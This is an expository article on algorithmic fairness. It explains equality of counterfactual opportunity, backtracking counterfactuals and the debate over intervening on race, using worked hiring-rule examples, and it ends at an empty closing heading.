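# Equality of Opportunity Defined Through Counterfactual Opportunity Sets: Individual and Group Criteria for Algorithmic Decisions

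## What it means for an algorithm to give people equal opportunity

Equality of counterfactual opportunity is a fairness criterion for decisions that an algorithm makes or informs, such as those in hiring, lending and university admissions. Researchers in algorithmic fairness turn ideas about discrimination into conditions they can check against a model and its data. Many of these conditions compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome, or how often the algorithm is wrong about each group. Equality of counterfactual opportunity instead concerns what people could do to get the outcome. An analyst identifies the changeable features that are relevant to the decision, works out what they would look like had the decision gone one way or the other, and checks whether the answer is the same for everybody.

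Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, a paper from the 2024 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), introduce the idea with a deliberately discriminatory hiring rule. An employer offers an applicant the job if the applicant belongs to the majority group or has the relevant qualification. Either is enough. In symbols the rule is

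Ŷ = A ∨ Q

where A is 1 for a member of the majority group and 0 for a member of the minority, Q is 1 for an applicant whose qualifications exceed some threshold and 0 for anyone else, and Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is 1 when the applicant gets an offer. The sign ∨ is the logical "or".

Under this rule, a minority applicant gets the offer only with the qualification (Q = 1), while a majority applicant gets it with or without the qualification. Bynum and colleagues count this as one opportunity for the minority applicant and two for the majority applicant. Each opportunity is a state of Q, which an applicant might be able to change. Group membership is fixed, so it does not count as an opportunity itself, but it determines how many states of Q lead to an offer.

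The count can differ between groups even when the results do not. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that every minority applicant in a particular year happens to have the qualification. The employer then makes everyone an offer, so the two groups have identical hiring rates. But the minority applicants still had only one way to get the job, because the employer would have rejected any of them who lacked the qualification and would still have hired a majority applicant who lacked it.

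### Notation and causal models

The symbols A, X, Ŷ and Y recur throughout the literature on these criteria. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age group on which unequal treatment is suspect. X is the person's other recorded features, called covariates. In the hiring example, X is the applicant's job-related qualifications, and Q records only whether X clears the threshold. Ŷ is the decision, or the prediction on which someone bases the decision. Y is the true label, the fact being predicted, such as whether the person would do the job well. Small letters stand for particular values, so A = a means "this person's group is a". An asterisk marks the version of a variable in an imagined world, so Ŷ* is the decision as it might have been in that world.

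The difference between Y and Ŷ matters because an older criterion, called "equal opportunity" since 2016, depends on both. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it with an example of university admissions, in which female students face barriers in early education that lower their entrance exam scores. A university that enforces the 2016 criterion admits the same proportion of women as of men among truly qualified applicants. Y is whether an applicant is truly qualified and Ŷ is whether they are admitted, so checking the criterion requires information about both. The hiring rule above doesn't involve Y, so we can count the ways each applicant could be hired without knowing who would have been good at the job.

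The same paper notes a limitation of the 2016 criterion, which is that it takes no account of how the groups came to differ. To take account of that, one needs some statement of what causes what, and in this literature the statement usually takes the form of a structural causal model. This is a set of equations, one for each observed variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and from unobserved background variables (also called exogenous variables). Background variables come from outside the model and no equation explains them. An example in von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, begins with two equations:

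X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

The original example is abstract, but X can stand for an applicant's qualification score and Y for their later performance at work. The sign := means that the right-hand side causes the left. Here, a better qualification raises performance, but performance doesn't affect the earlier qualification. U_X is everything outside the model that determines the qualification, including schooling, health and luck. U_Y is everything apart from the qualification that affects performance.

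The values of the background variables determine everything else. An applicant with U_X = 1 and U_Y = 1 has a qualification score of 1 and a performance of 1 + 1 = 2. In this model, someone who observes X = 1 and Y = 2 can also infer that U_X was 1 and U_Y was 2 − 1 = 1, a step known as abduction. Another applicant with X = 2 and Y = 2 performs just as well but has a different background, U_X = 2 and U_Y = 0. If an observer knows only that Y = 2, any pair of background values that add up to 2 will fit, so abduction gives a range of possibilities instead of a single answer.

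The equations are deterministic, so two applicants with the same values of the background variables U_X and U_Y are alike in every observed respect. All randomness comes from these variables, which von Kügelgen and colleagues take to be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Across the population, X therefore has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y has mean 0 and variance 2.

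If things had gone differently for a particular person, therefore, either one of the equations would have failed or the person's background would have been different. Bynum and colleagues keep every equation in place and vary the background, a procedure called backtracking.

The hiring example has the same structure. In its simplest form, A := U_A, X := U_X, and the decision equation is the employer's rule. A does not appear in the equation for X, so the two groups are equally qualified on average and all of the unfairness comes from the decision.

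In a variant constructed for illustration, the unfairness lies in the qualification X instead. The employer offers the job to anyone whose X exceeds the threshold t, regardless of group, but X := A + U_X, where A stands for whatever gives members of the majority a head start of one point. A majority applicant therefore gets the offer if U_X is above t − 1, while a minority applicant gets it only if U_X is above t. Minority applicants need a more favourable background to get the same offer, even if the employer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

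### Fair contests and fair chances

Whether the employer in the variant gives people equal opportunity depends on how equal opportunity is defined. Formal equality of opportunity requires a fair contest at the moment of decision, in which anyone can apply and selectors consider relevant qualifications while disregarding irrelevant facts such as race or family connections. Substantive equality of opportunity also requires that people have had fair chances to become qualified. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, Gideon Elford places conceptions of equal opportunity on a spectrum from formal to substantive, according to how wide a range of factors each treats as an obstacle. He illustrates the difference between the two ends with an example that the philosopher Bernard Williams devised in 1962. In an imagined society, a prestigious warrior class used to recruit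 only from wealthy families. Reformers open the competition to everyone and select purely on physical strength, but the rest of the population is so undernourished that the wealthy still take every place. The contest is now formally fair, but the poor have no more realistic prospect of winning than before.

The original hiring rule fails even the formal standard, because the employer waives the qualification for one group. The variant meets the formal standard but fails the substantive one, as the warrior society does, except that the advantage is a one-point head start instead of food.

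Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Towards Substantive Conceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that formal doctrines have a "before" problem and an "after" problem. Before the contest, people with advantages convert them into qualifications. After it, the winners get the training and experience that come with the job, which help them win the next contest. Their earlier paper, *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021), gives an example that combines the two problems. Investment banks deny women the professional opportunities that they give to men, so women end up with smaller portfolios and slower promotions. When a bank later fills a senior post strictly on the candidates' records, men tend to win it. Over time, the difference in records seems to explain the difference in careers, and people overlook the discrimination that produced the records. The philosopher Elizabeth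 Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

In machine learning, the nearest thing to a purely formal approach is "fairness through blindness", which means deleting the protected attribute from the data. Removing A from the hiring rule leaves Ŷ = Q, which gives everyone the same single way to be hired. Bynum and colleagues note in a footnote that whether this is enough depends on whether Q measures only morally relevant qualifications or also different levels of access to resources. If Q is a professional certificate whose price keeps most of the minority from getting it, the blind rule preserves much of the old hiring pattern. The equation does not show which of these Q measures. The causal model can represent a relationship between group and qualification, but someone still has to judge whether that relationship is an injustice.

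### From undue burden to opportunity sets

The proposal developed over about a year, starting with *Counterfactual Fairness Without Modularity*, an abstract by Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich for a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The abstract aimed to repair an existing criterion called counterfactual fairness, under which a decision about a person should be the same had that person belonged to another group. Computing this normally involves setting the group variable A to a new value in the causal model and leaving all the other equations alone. This procedure assumes modularity, meaning that one can alter the mechanism behind one variable without disturbing the mechanisms behind the others. That assumption is doubtful for social categories. The later IJCAI paper gives the example of US census data, where birthplace, racial category, ethnicity and socioeconomic status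 often define one another, so it is hard to say what it would mean to change one and leave the rest alone.

The ICML abstract proposed two remedies. The first, which the IJCAI paper does not take up, was to represent troublesome categories as entities in a database instead of as attributes of individuals. The second was to use backtracking, the subject of *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness*, which the same authors presented at a NeurIPS workshop on 15 December 2023. *Backtracking Counterfactual Fairness* expressed the intuition as a question to the person the algorithm has judged: "would changing your predicted outcome place an undue burden on you?" The definition left open what makes a burden undue, so that people with different moral views could specify it differently.

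Bynum and colleagues released a preprint of the full paper in January 2024, and the IJCAI version followed later that year. The full paper replaces the earlier single notion of a burden with two separate quantities, opportunity and effort. For example, a person may have a way to get a job but need a lot of effort to get it. With these definitions, researchers can ask what opportunities different individuals have, whether access to opportunity varies with group membership, and how much effort a different outcome would require of a person or a group.

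The opportunity set, written S, connects opportunity to the causal model. Bynum and colleagues define it as a set of mutable covariates, or features a person could change, "that we believe capture opportunity" in a particular decision. In the hiring example, S could contain just X, the qualifications. Arif Khan and colleagues, who share an author with the IJCAI paper, use the phrase in a different sense, taken from political philosophy. In that sense, a person's opportunity set is all the opportunities open to them over a lifetime, and one person's set can be larger than another's. S is only a list of variables, and it is the same for everyone subject to the algorithm's decisions. The values of those variables can differ between people, both in fact and in the imagined worlds where the decision comes out another way.

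The approach is still new. The IJCAI paper is presented as a first step in a wider research agenda, and work on the underlying methods continues. *Transporting the Past* (2026), which treats backtracking with the mathematics of moving one probability distribution onto another, cites the IJCAI paper. An employer or regulator needs to know what is established about a hiring rule when it meets these criteria, and what problems the criteria could miss, either in the rule or in how applicants gained their qualifications.

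## Imagining another outcome while keeping a person's group fixed

An analyst who asks what would have happened had a decision gone the other way must also say what else would have been different. Backtracking counterfactuals, which Bynum and colleagues use, change the person's background variables and keep every equation in the causal model. Most research on causal fairness instead uses interventional counterfactuals, which override one equation and leave the background variables unchanged.

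### Overriding an equation

The standard procedure for an interventional counterfactual has three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Von Kügelgen and colleagues illustrate it by adding a third equation to the two in the previous section:

X := U_X

Y := X + U_Y

Z := X + Y + U_Z

X could be an applicant's qualification score, Y their later performance, and Z their pay, which depends on both. Suppose that X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and we want to know what would have happened had Y been 3.

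Abduction gives U_X = 1 and U_Y = 1, as before, and U_Z = −1. Action replaces the second equation with Y := 3, so performance no longer depends on qualification. Prediction solves the altered equations with the same background values. The only solution is X = 1 and Z = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The change in performance affects pay but leaves qualification unchanged, because qualification is a cause of performance and not an effect of it.

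Looking at people whose performance really is 3 would give a different result. Their average qualification is 1.5 and their average pay is 4.5, because high performance is normally a sign of good qualifications. An intervention removes that connection. The philosopher David Lewis called such local breaks in the laws of nature "small miracles".

### The dispute over intervening on race

Counterfactual fairness applies this procedure to the group variable A. An old practical objection is that nobody can assign a person a different race. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts their school with the followers of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who accept causal claims about things that nobody can manipulate, such as the moon, if one can describe a hypothetical intervention.

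The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this debate "has proceeded on the wrong terms". Her objection concerns what race is, so it would stand even if someone could change a person's race at will. She and the philosopher Lily Hu developed the objection for machine learning in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the school accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, since women applied more often to the competitive ones. Causal diagrams of the case usually show sex as a cause of department choice, and both as causes of admission.

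Such a diagram is modular, which implies that one could change the link between sex and department choice while sex itself stayed the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this misunderstands social categories. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society, so it constitutes the category rather than being one of its effects. They compare this to being Catholic, where belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are neither causes nor effects of a separate trait of Catholicism. If all Catholics began attending Saturday services at a temple instead, a modular model would imply that Catholicism was otherwise unchanged and had the same causal powers.

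Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask which theory of race could make the intervention meaningful. Racial sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to vary. Social constructivists hold that racial categories are products of history and power, so race is hard to vary apart from its social setting. That leaves the view that race is a biological attribute of the individual, which Kasirzadeh and Smart regard as scientifically outdated and potentially harmful.

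Hu also illustrates the practical difficulty with an example that Jessica Hullman quotes in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*. Jamal is a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a predominantly Black high school. His white counterpart could be a student at the same school with the same 3.7, a student there with a 3.9 (to allow for the school's racial gap in grades), or a student with a 3.82 at a predominantly white school nearby. An employer might treat Jamal the same as one of these counterparts and worse than another.

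Defenders of interventions have several replies. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, treats an idealised intervention on race as shorthand for a combination of more specific ones, each of which may be feasible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For instance, changing the name on a job application changes how an employer perceives the applicant's race. Loftus later co-wrote the backtracking proposal. Silva dismisses the objection as "an old favorite zombie" in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023), Weinberger argues that name experiments manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself, and that this view is compatible with social constructivism.

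In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think that the appeal to signals works only if names, schools and social position are all signals of race and not parts of it, which gives up the richer kind of constructivism that motivated the objection. They propose putting race and its constituents in separate models, linked by a mapping. When a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object, the object's being red is a cause of the pecking, even though nobody can change its colour from red to blue without also changing its shade. Similarly, intervening on race means changing some of the lower-level features that make it up, and it is not a defect that the two change together.

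We must still choose which features to hold fixed. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this choice with the US Supreme Court case of a man fired for being gay. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. The comparisons differ in whether sexual orientation stays fixed when sex changes, and choosing between them requires a moral judgement about discrimination.

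The choice of which traits change with race can decide what a study finds. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that actual or presumed descent determines who belongs to a racial category, so one can define an effect of race that holds all other traits equal and another that lets them vary as they do in society. In his reanalysis of a Spanish-language campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate when the other traits were equal, but did show one when those traits varied with ethnicity. The critics are closer to this position than their early papers suggest. In a later paper, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann write that empirical tests of discrimination are possible but require a theory of what race is and another of what fair treatment would be. The replies rebut the claim that an effect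 of race cannot be defined at all, but the analyst must still decide which traits should change with race.

### Changing the background instead

Backtracking imagines a different decision while keeping the person's race fixed. *Transporting the Past* shows how this differs from intervention with an example of two production lines controlled by the same stop signal. Both lines have stopped, and we want to know whether line B would have kept running if line A had. Under intervention, someone forces line A to run, so the signal is still on and line B still stops. Under backtracking, the controls work normally, so line A could have kept running only if the signal had been off, and then line B would have kept running too. Both answers are correct, but for different questions, and backtracking suits the question of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change.

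In the applicant's case, the equation Y := X + U_Y now stays in force. For performance to be 3 instead of 2, the alternative background values, marked with asterisks, must satisfy U_X* + U_Y* = 3. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give three of the infinitely many solutions:

| Explanation of the higher performance | U_X* | U_Y* | U_Z* | Qualification X* | Pay Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other influences on performance were better | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
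| The applicant was better qualified | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The top row gives the same answer as the intervention. The other two rows give higher pay, because a better qualification raises pay both directly and through performance. U_Z could also change, although the higher performance doesn't require it.

Choosing among these possibilities, or averaging over them, requires a backtracking conditional, written P_B(U* | U). For each actual background u, it gives the probability of every alternative background u*. Multiplying it by the ordinary probability of u gives a joint distribution over pairs of actual and alternative backgrounds:

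P_B(u*, u) = P(u) × P_B(u* | u)

The calculation then has three steps. Cross-world abduction discards every pair in which u conflicts with the observed facts or u* fails to produce the supposed outcome, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Marginalisation adds up the probabilities of the pairs that share the same u*, which leaves a distribution over only the alternative backgrounds. Prediction applies the original equations to those backgrounds.

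Von Kügelgen and colleagues apply this to the applicant with a normal distribution centred on the actual background, so that small changes are likelier than large ones. They let the variances of the changes in U_X and U_Y differ, and write r for the first variance divided by the second. Abduction leaves one actual background, (1, 1, −1), and only those alternatives in which U_X* + U_Y* = 3. After marginalisation and prediction, the averages are:

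mean of X* = 1 + r/(1 + r)

mean of Z* = 3 + r/(1 + r)

If qualifications are much harder to change than the other influences on performance, r is near 0 and the averages approach the interventional answer of 1 and 3. If both are equally easy to change, r = 1 and the averages are 1.5 and 3.5. If qualifications are much easier to change, the averages approach 2 and 4. The facts about the applicant are the same in all three cases, so the answer depends on an assumption about how easily each part of their background could have been different.

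### What a person could have changed

Bynum and colleagues use the backtracking conditional to represent agency. They divide the background variables into mutable ones, m, and immutable ones, n, and propose a "non-informative" conditional:

P_B(m*, n* | m, n) = P_M(m*) if n* = n, and 0 otherwise

Here P_M is the distribution of the mutable variables in the whole population. The model keeps the immutable variables, including those that determine group membership, at their actual values and redraws the mutable variables from P_M, regardless of the person's actual values for them. According to Bynum and colleagues, this makes sense if people can change their mutable features by any amount. They prefer to establish first which changes are possible and to consider their difficulty separately.

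Another version is centred on the person. For the hiring rule Ŷ = A ∨ Q, qualifications X have mean 0 and variance 1, and the threshold for Q is 0. Each alternative value of U_X is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 around the applicant's actual value, while group membership stays fixed.

The non-informative and person-centred conditionals can give quite different results for the same people. For example, suppose two minority applicants have qualification scores of −0.5 and −2, and neither gets an offer. The following figures come from applying the definitions and are not in the paper. Under the non-informative conditional, half of the redrawn scores clear the threshold for either applicant, and those scores average 0.80. Under the person-centred conditional, 31% of the alternative scores clear it for the applicant at −0.5, and those scores average 0.64. For the applicant at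 −2, only 2% clear it, and those scores average 0.37. This average is lower because a fairly small change that lifts someone over the threshold from far below usually leaves them just above it.

The person-centred conditional therefore already includes some of the difficulty of changing in its choice of imagined worlds. Its variance sets how far people can move, and a larger variance would make the applicant at −2 look less constrained. The non-informative conditional does not require choosing a variance, but it involves another choice, which is to weight each value by how common it is in the population. A qualification that few people have gets little weight, even if a particular applicant could easily have obtained it. This conditional also ignores the applicant's own record. In the example with X, Y and Z, redrawing all three background variables when Y* = 3 gives an average qualification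 of 1.5 and average pay of 4.5, the same as the averages among people whose performance is 3.

Bynum and colleagues allow any other conditional that keeps the immutable variables fixed, so a researcher could in principle use evidence about how people's qualifications change over time. That evidence would still need interpretation, because people who did not retrain may have been unable to afford retraining or may not have wanted it.

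### What data can and cannot settle

If the causal model is right, data on actual people can show how often each background occurs. But we never observe the same applicant in both worlds, so the data do not show which alternative background belongs with which actual one, as de Aguas and Jullum (2026) point out in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*. The backtracking conditional is therefore an assumption, and they recommend checking how much the results change under different versions of it.

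Interventional counterfactuals have a similar but less visible problem. Silva compares two models of how a group A affects a feature X. In one, X = A + ε, so a person has the same individual deviation ε whichever group they belong to. In the other, each person has a separate deviation for each group. If the deviations have the same distribution, no experiment can distinguish the models, because each person can be observed in only one group. Yet the choice of model can determine whether a predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness. Interventions give a single answer in the applicant example partly because the equations already include assumptions of this kind.

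Backtracking can also fail to give any answer. An intervention can always force the supposed outcome, but a change of background cannot produce an outcome that the equations rule out. Von Kügelgen and colleagues mention the case Y := X, in which no background makes Y differ from X. Applying the definitions to the hiring rule gives a more important case. A majority applicant with A fixed at 1 always gets an offer, whatever their qualifications. The employer rejects this person in no imagined world, so calculating the distribution of qualifications in such worlds would mean dividing by zero. A comparison of what rejection would involve for each group therefore has an answer only for the minority, and the majority's answer is missing because of the same privilege that makes the rule unfair.

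Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest a way to combine both kinds of counterfactual. They add a variable to each equation that can replace the equation with an imposed value, so that an imagined world can include interventions where backtracking alone would fail. In the hiring case, this would make rejection possible, but only by overriding the employer's rule, so the majority applicant's qualifications would play no part.

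Different causal structures can also give the same backtracking answers. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider two variables, X and Y, that always equal the same background variable U. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or U might cause both directly. In all three cases X = U and Y = U, so any given change in U produces the same values of X and Y. Backtracking answers depend only on the overall mapping from background to observed variables, so models with the same mapping and background give the same results under a given conditional. An analyst therefore needs less causal knowledge than for an interventional counterfactual, but cannot use the answers to find out what causes what.

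### Restricting and selecting the alternatives

Two papers from late 2026 address the problem that many answers are possible. In October, De Aguas and Jullum separated two choices that the backtracking conditional combines. The scope is the list of background variables that may differ between the worlds, and the kernel is the probability of each change to those variables. Background variables outside the scope keep their actual values, whereas a preference for small changes only makes large ones less likely. The non-informative conditional has the mutable variables as its scope and the population distribution as its kernel.

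This gives clearer answers in the earlier example. If only U_Y may change, the applicant's pay is 3, as under the intervention. If only U_X may change, it is 4. If only U_Z may change, there is no answer, because other influences on pay don't affect performance. De Aguas and Jullum prove that widening the scope never makes a possible outcome impossible, provided the wider scope still permits every change the narrower one did. They also caution that the scope applies to background variables, not observed features. A better qualification can still raise an applicant's pay even if the applicant's own influences on pay stay fixed.

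*Transporting the Past*, from November, replaces the preset conditional with a rule for selecting alternatives. The rule selects the distribution of alternative backgrounds that produces the supposed outcome while minimizing the average squared distance between each actual background and its paired alternative, a measure from optimal transport. For the applicant, the closest background to (1, 1, −1) that gives a performance of 3 is (1.5, 1.5, −1), so pay would be 3.5.

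The method is most useful when the facts leave the background uncertain. If we know only that Y = 2, so that U_X and U_Y add up to 2, the smallest change that makes them add up to 3 is to raise each by 0.5. Our uncertainty about the applicant's background then carries over into the imagined world. The paper also offers a version that requires the alternative background variables to remain independent of one another, as they are in the original model. In this example, independence removes the uncertainty, because two independent variables can have a fixed sum only if neither varies. The smallest change then sets each to 1.5. These calculations apply the paper's definitions to the earlier example.

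Which change is smallest still depends on how we measure distance. If we count changes in U_X as twice as long, the closest background gives a qualification of 1.2 and pay of 3.2 instead of 1.5 and 3.5. The paper acknowledges that preferring the smallest change is a modelling choice, and it assumes that the causal model is already known. Its method makes one choice systematically, and de Aguas and Jullum's makes another explicit, but neither shows which parts of a person's life could have been different.

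### Does backtracking avoid the objection about race?

Bynum and colleagues say that backtracking lets them avoid assuming modularity, because it does not interfere with any mechanism. This is correct, at least for the calculation, which does not require anyone to say what a Black applicant would have been like as a white applicant. It also does not depend on whether group membership causes a person's circumstances or is only associated with them. In their simulated hiring data, where the protected attribute is age, they write an equation in which age group affects age-related circumstances, but note that they do not mean it causally. The equation only makes the two variables depend on each other.

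Holding race fixed keeps it out of the imagined changes, which backtracking alone would not do. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proves that when the observed variables uniquely determine the background, a suitable alternative background can reproduce any interventional counterfactual. If the model allowed the background of A to change, backtracking could bring back the comparison that critics of interventions reject.

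To hold race fixed, the analyst must also separate it from whatever can change. Bynum and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that the unobserved causes divide into an immutable part related to age and a mutable part unrelated to it. Their non-informative conditional depends on this kind of independence. If the mutable variables were related to the person's group, the model would still redraw them as if they were not.

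A calculation with the variant hiring rule from the previous section shows how much the division matters. The employer there hires anyone whose qualification X exceeds a threshold, but majority applicants have a one-point head start, so X := A + U_X. Suppose that the threshold is 1, the groups are equally large and U_X has mean 0 and variance 1 in both. If we hold A fixed and redraw U_X, the average qualification in worlds where the applicant gets an offer is 1.80 for the majority and 1.53 for the minority. Half of the majority's redrawn qualifications exceed the threshold, compared with 16% of the minority's.

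Suppose another analyst writes X := U_X and treats the head start as part of U_X, whose mean is then 1 for the majority and 0 for the minority. The observed data are identical. But if this analyst treats all of U_X as mutable and redraws it from the whole population, applicants from both groups get imagined scores from the same distribution, and the comparison no longer reflects the unequal head start. In either group, 33% of redrawn scores clear the threshold, and the average among those who receive an offer is 1.73. The second model breaks the independence requirement, but the analyst could not learn from the data on qualifications and hiring that the head start is immutable. That requires knowledge of how people acquire qualifications.

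The requirement is especially hard to meet for race. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) does not assume at any stage that race shares no causes with a person's other features, and it examines when, if ever, a model with independent background variables could describe such data. For example, parents' race and circumstances affect both a child's race and the child's schooling. One can treat all of these as immutable, but then much of what looks like an applicant's own effort may also count as immutable.

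If race is partly made up of features such as neighbourhood and education, then redrawing those features while race stays fixed separates things that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say belong together. Their own account softens this problem for individuals. They accept that a particular Catholic may reject the Pope's authority and still be Catholic, and they object mainly to treating such cases as evidence of what Catholicism does on its own. Leavitt likewise argues that a white person arrested in a mostly Black neighbourhood is unexpected but still white. It is therefore coherent to imagine one applicant with a different education and the same race, in a society where race means what it does now. It is harder to decide which education to imagine. Redrawing a Black applicant's schooling from the whole population treats the schools that white children attend as equally open to that applicant, while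 redrawing it only from other Black people's schooling treats existing segregation as a limit on what the applicant could have done.

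## Opportunity realised and opportunity available

Once an analyst has chosen a backtracking conditional, each applicant has a range of imagined worlds, some ending in an offer and others in rejection. Bynum and colleagues define an applicant's counterfactual opportunity to get a given decision as what the applicant's changeable features are like in the worlds that end in that decision. Realised opportunity is what those features were actually like.

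### The four definitions

The opportunity set S lists the features in question, such as {X} for the hiring rule. It can include any mutable variables from the causal model, either observed (V) or background (U), so S ⊆ U ∪ V. The analyst has to infer the value of any background variable in S by abduction. Which features belong in S is partly a moral question. An applicant's opportunity consists of values for the features in S, either the actual values or a distribution over possible ones.

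An individual's realised opportunity is simply s, the observed value of S. An applicant with a qualification score of 1.2 has a realised opportunity of 1.2, whatever their group. Their counterfactual opportunity to get outcome y* is

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a)

The vertical bar means "given". The last three conditions are the actual person's decision, covariates and group. Ŷ* = y* selects the imagined worlds in which the decision is y*. y* can be the decision the person actually received, so someone with an offer also has a counterfactual opportunity to get one. That opportunity is the range of qualifications they might have had and still received the offer. Under the hiring rule, the condition Ŷ = y adds no information, because X and A already determine the decision. It would add information if the employer also relied on luck or on something absent from the records.

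For a group, G = g picks out the members. G can be the protected attribute, other covariates or both, so a group could be all minority applicants or only those with a particular score. The group's realised opportunity to get y and its counterfactual opportunity to get y* are, respectively:

P(S | Ŷ = y, G = g)

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, G = g)

Realised opportunity covers only the members who received y, while counterfactual opportunity covers all members, whatever decision they received, and describes them in the imagined worlds where they get y*.

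These definitions reproduce the count of opportunities in the original hiring example. Suppose that S = {Q}, where Q is 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for others, and that half of all applicants are qualified. In the worlds that end in an offer, a minority applicant always has Q = 1, while a majority applicant has Q = 1 in half of them and Q = 0 in the other half. Q therefore has one possible value for the minority applicant and two for the majority applicant. A continuous score such as X has infinitely many possible values, so we have to compare distributions instead of counting values.

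### Redrawing qualifications from the population

In the version of the example that Bynum and colleagues plot, X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and an applicant is qualified if X is above 0. Let S = {X}. We start with the non-informative conditional, which redraws X from the population. The numbers below for the hiring rule follow from the definitions but do not appear in the paper.

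A minority applicant gets an offer only in worlds where X* is above 0. In those worlds, X* follows the upper half of the normal curve, rescaled to a total probability of 1, with a mean of √(2/π), or about 0.80. A majority applicant gets an offer in every world, so X* follows the whole normal curve, with a mean of 0. The minority mean is higher because minority applicants face a stricter requirement, not because they have a better opportunity.

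A minority applicant's scores average −0.80 across the worlds that end in rejection. A majority applicant has no such worlds, so the distribution is undefined. The majority's realised opportunity to be rejected is also undefined, because the employer never rejects anyone from the majority.

Summarising each group by a single value can obscure the difference between them. De Aguas and Jullum define the explanation for a desired outcome as the most probable value of the explanatory features among the worlds where that outcome occurs. This value is a score of 0 for the majority and just above 0 for the minority. The two explanations are practically the same, even though half the range of scores is available to only one group.

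In this example, each group's counterfactual opportunity to get an offer is the same as its realised opportunity. Minority applicants who actually got an offer have scores above 0 with a mean of 0.80, and majority applicants who got one have a mean score of 0. The two opportunities match under the assumption that mutable and immutable background variables are independent, because redrawing the mutable ones for everyone then leaves the population as a whole statistically unchanged. If immutable variables alone determine who is in a group, an analyst can find its counterfactual opportunity using only the members who actually received the decision.

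Realised and counterfactual opportunity can differ when the group's definition includes something changeable. For example, the employer hired none of the minority applicants whose score is exactly −1, so their realised opportunity to get an offer is undefined. But once we redraw their scores, their counterfactual opportunity is the upper half of the normal curve, as it is for every other minority applicant.

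### Starting from the applicant's own score

Bynum and colleagues' plot actually uses the person-centred conditional. Consider a minority applicant with X = −1. Their imagined scores have mean −1 and variance 1, so about 16% of them are above 0. The average score in the worlds with an offer is

−1 + φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) ≈ −1 + 1.525 ≈ 0.53

where φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1 and Φ(1) is the area to the left of that point.

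When we redraw from the population, the same applicant has a 50% chance of an offer and an average score of 0.80 in the worlds with an offer. An offer requires a score above 0 in both calculations, but the person-centred conditional makes small changes more likely than large ones. As a result, only 14% of its worlds with an offer have a score above 1, compared with 32% when we redraw from the population. A majority applicant who also starts from −1 gets an offer in every imagined world, with an average score of −1.

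A different account of the applicant's situation leads to the same numbers. Suppose X := Z + U_X, where Z is a disadvantage of −1 that the applicant cannot change, such as the lasting effect of poor early schooling, and we redraw only U_X from a standard normal distribution. The imagined scores again have mean −1 and variance 1, so the chance of an offer is 16% and the average score among those that earn an offer is 0.53. We can't tell from the distribution whether −1 reflects the applicant's current position or a permanent disadvantage.

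When the person-centred conditional is applied to a group, it spreads out the scores, because adding an independent change with variance 1 to everyone's score raises the population variance from 1 to 2. The minority's average score in worlds with an offer becomes 1.13, compared with 0.80 among minority applicants whom the employer actually hired, even though the hiring rule is no stricter. De Aguas and Jullum avoid this by using a Gaussian copula as the conditional, which sets a correlation ρ between actual and imagined backgrounds without changing how backgrounds are distributed in the population. In the hiring example, the minority's average then stays at 0.80 for any ρ below 1. The average for the applicant at −1 still falls as ρ rises, from 0.80 when ρ is 0 to 0.54 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.16 when ρ is 0.9.

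Bynum and colleagues also let the analyst add the actual decision to the group's conditions, which limits the group to, say, people the employer rejected. Under the person-centred conditional, this lowers the minority's average from 1.13 to 0.66, because it leaves out applicants who were already qualified and whose imagined scores tend to be high. Under the non-informative conditional, the average remains 0.80, because the new scores don't depend on the old ones.

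*Transporting the Past* measures this sensitivity in two small synthetic models by varying the conditional while keeping the facts and the supposed outcome the same. In one model, raising the parameter of a Gaussian conditional from 0.5 to 50 reduced the distance between actual and imagined backgrounds from 2.57 to 0.15. The spread of the imagined outcomes also changed, but differently in the two models.

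### How likely an offer is, and what comes with it

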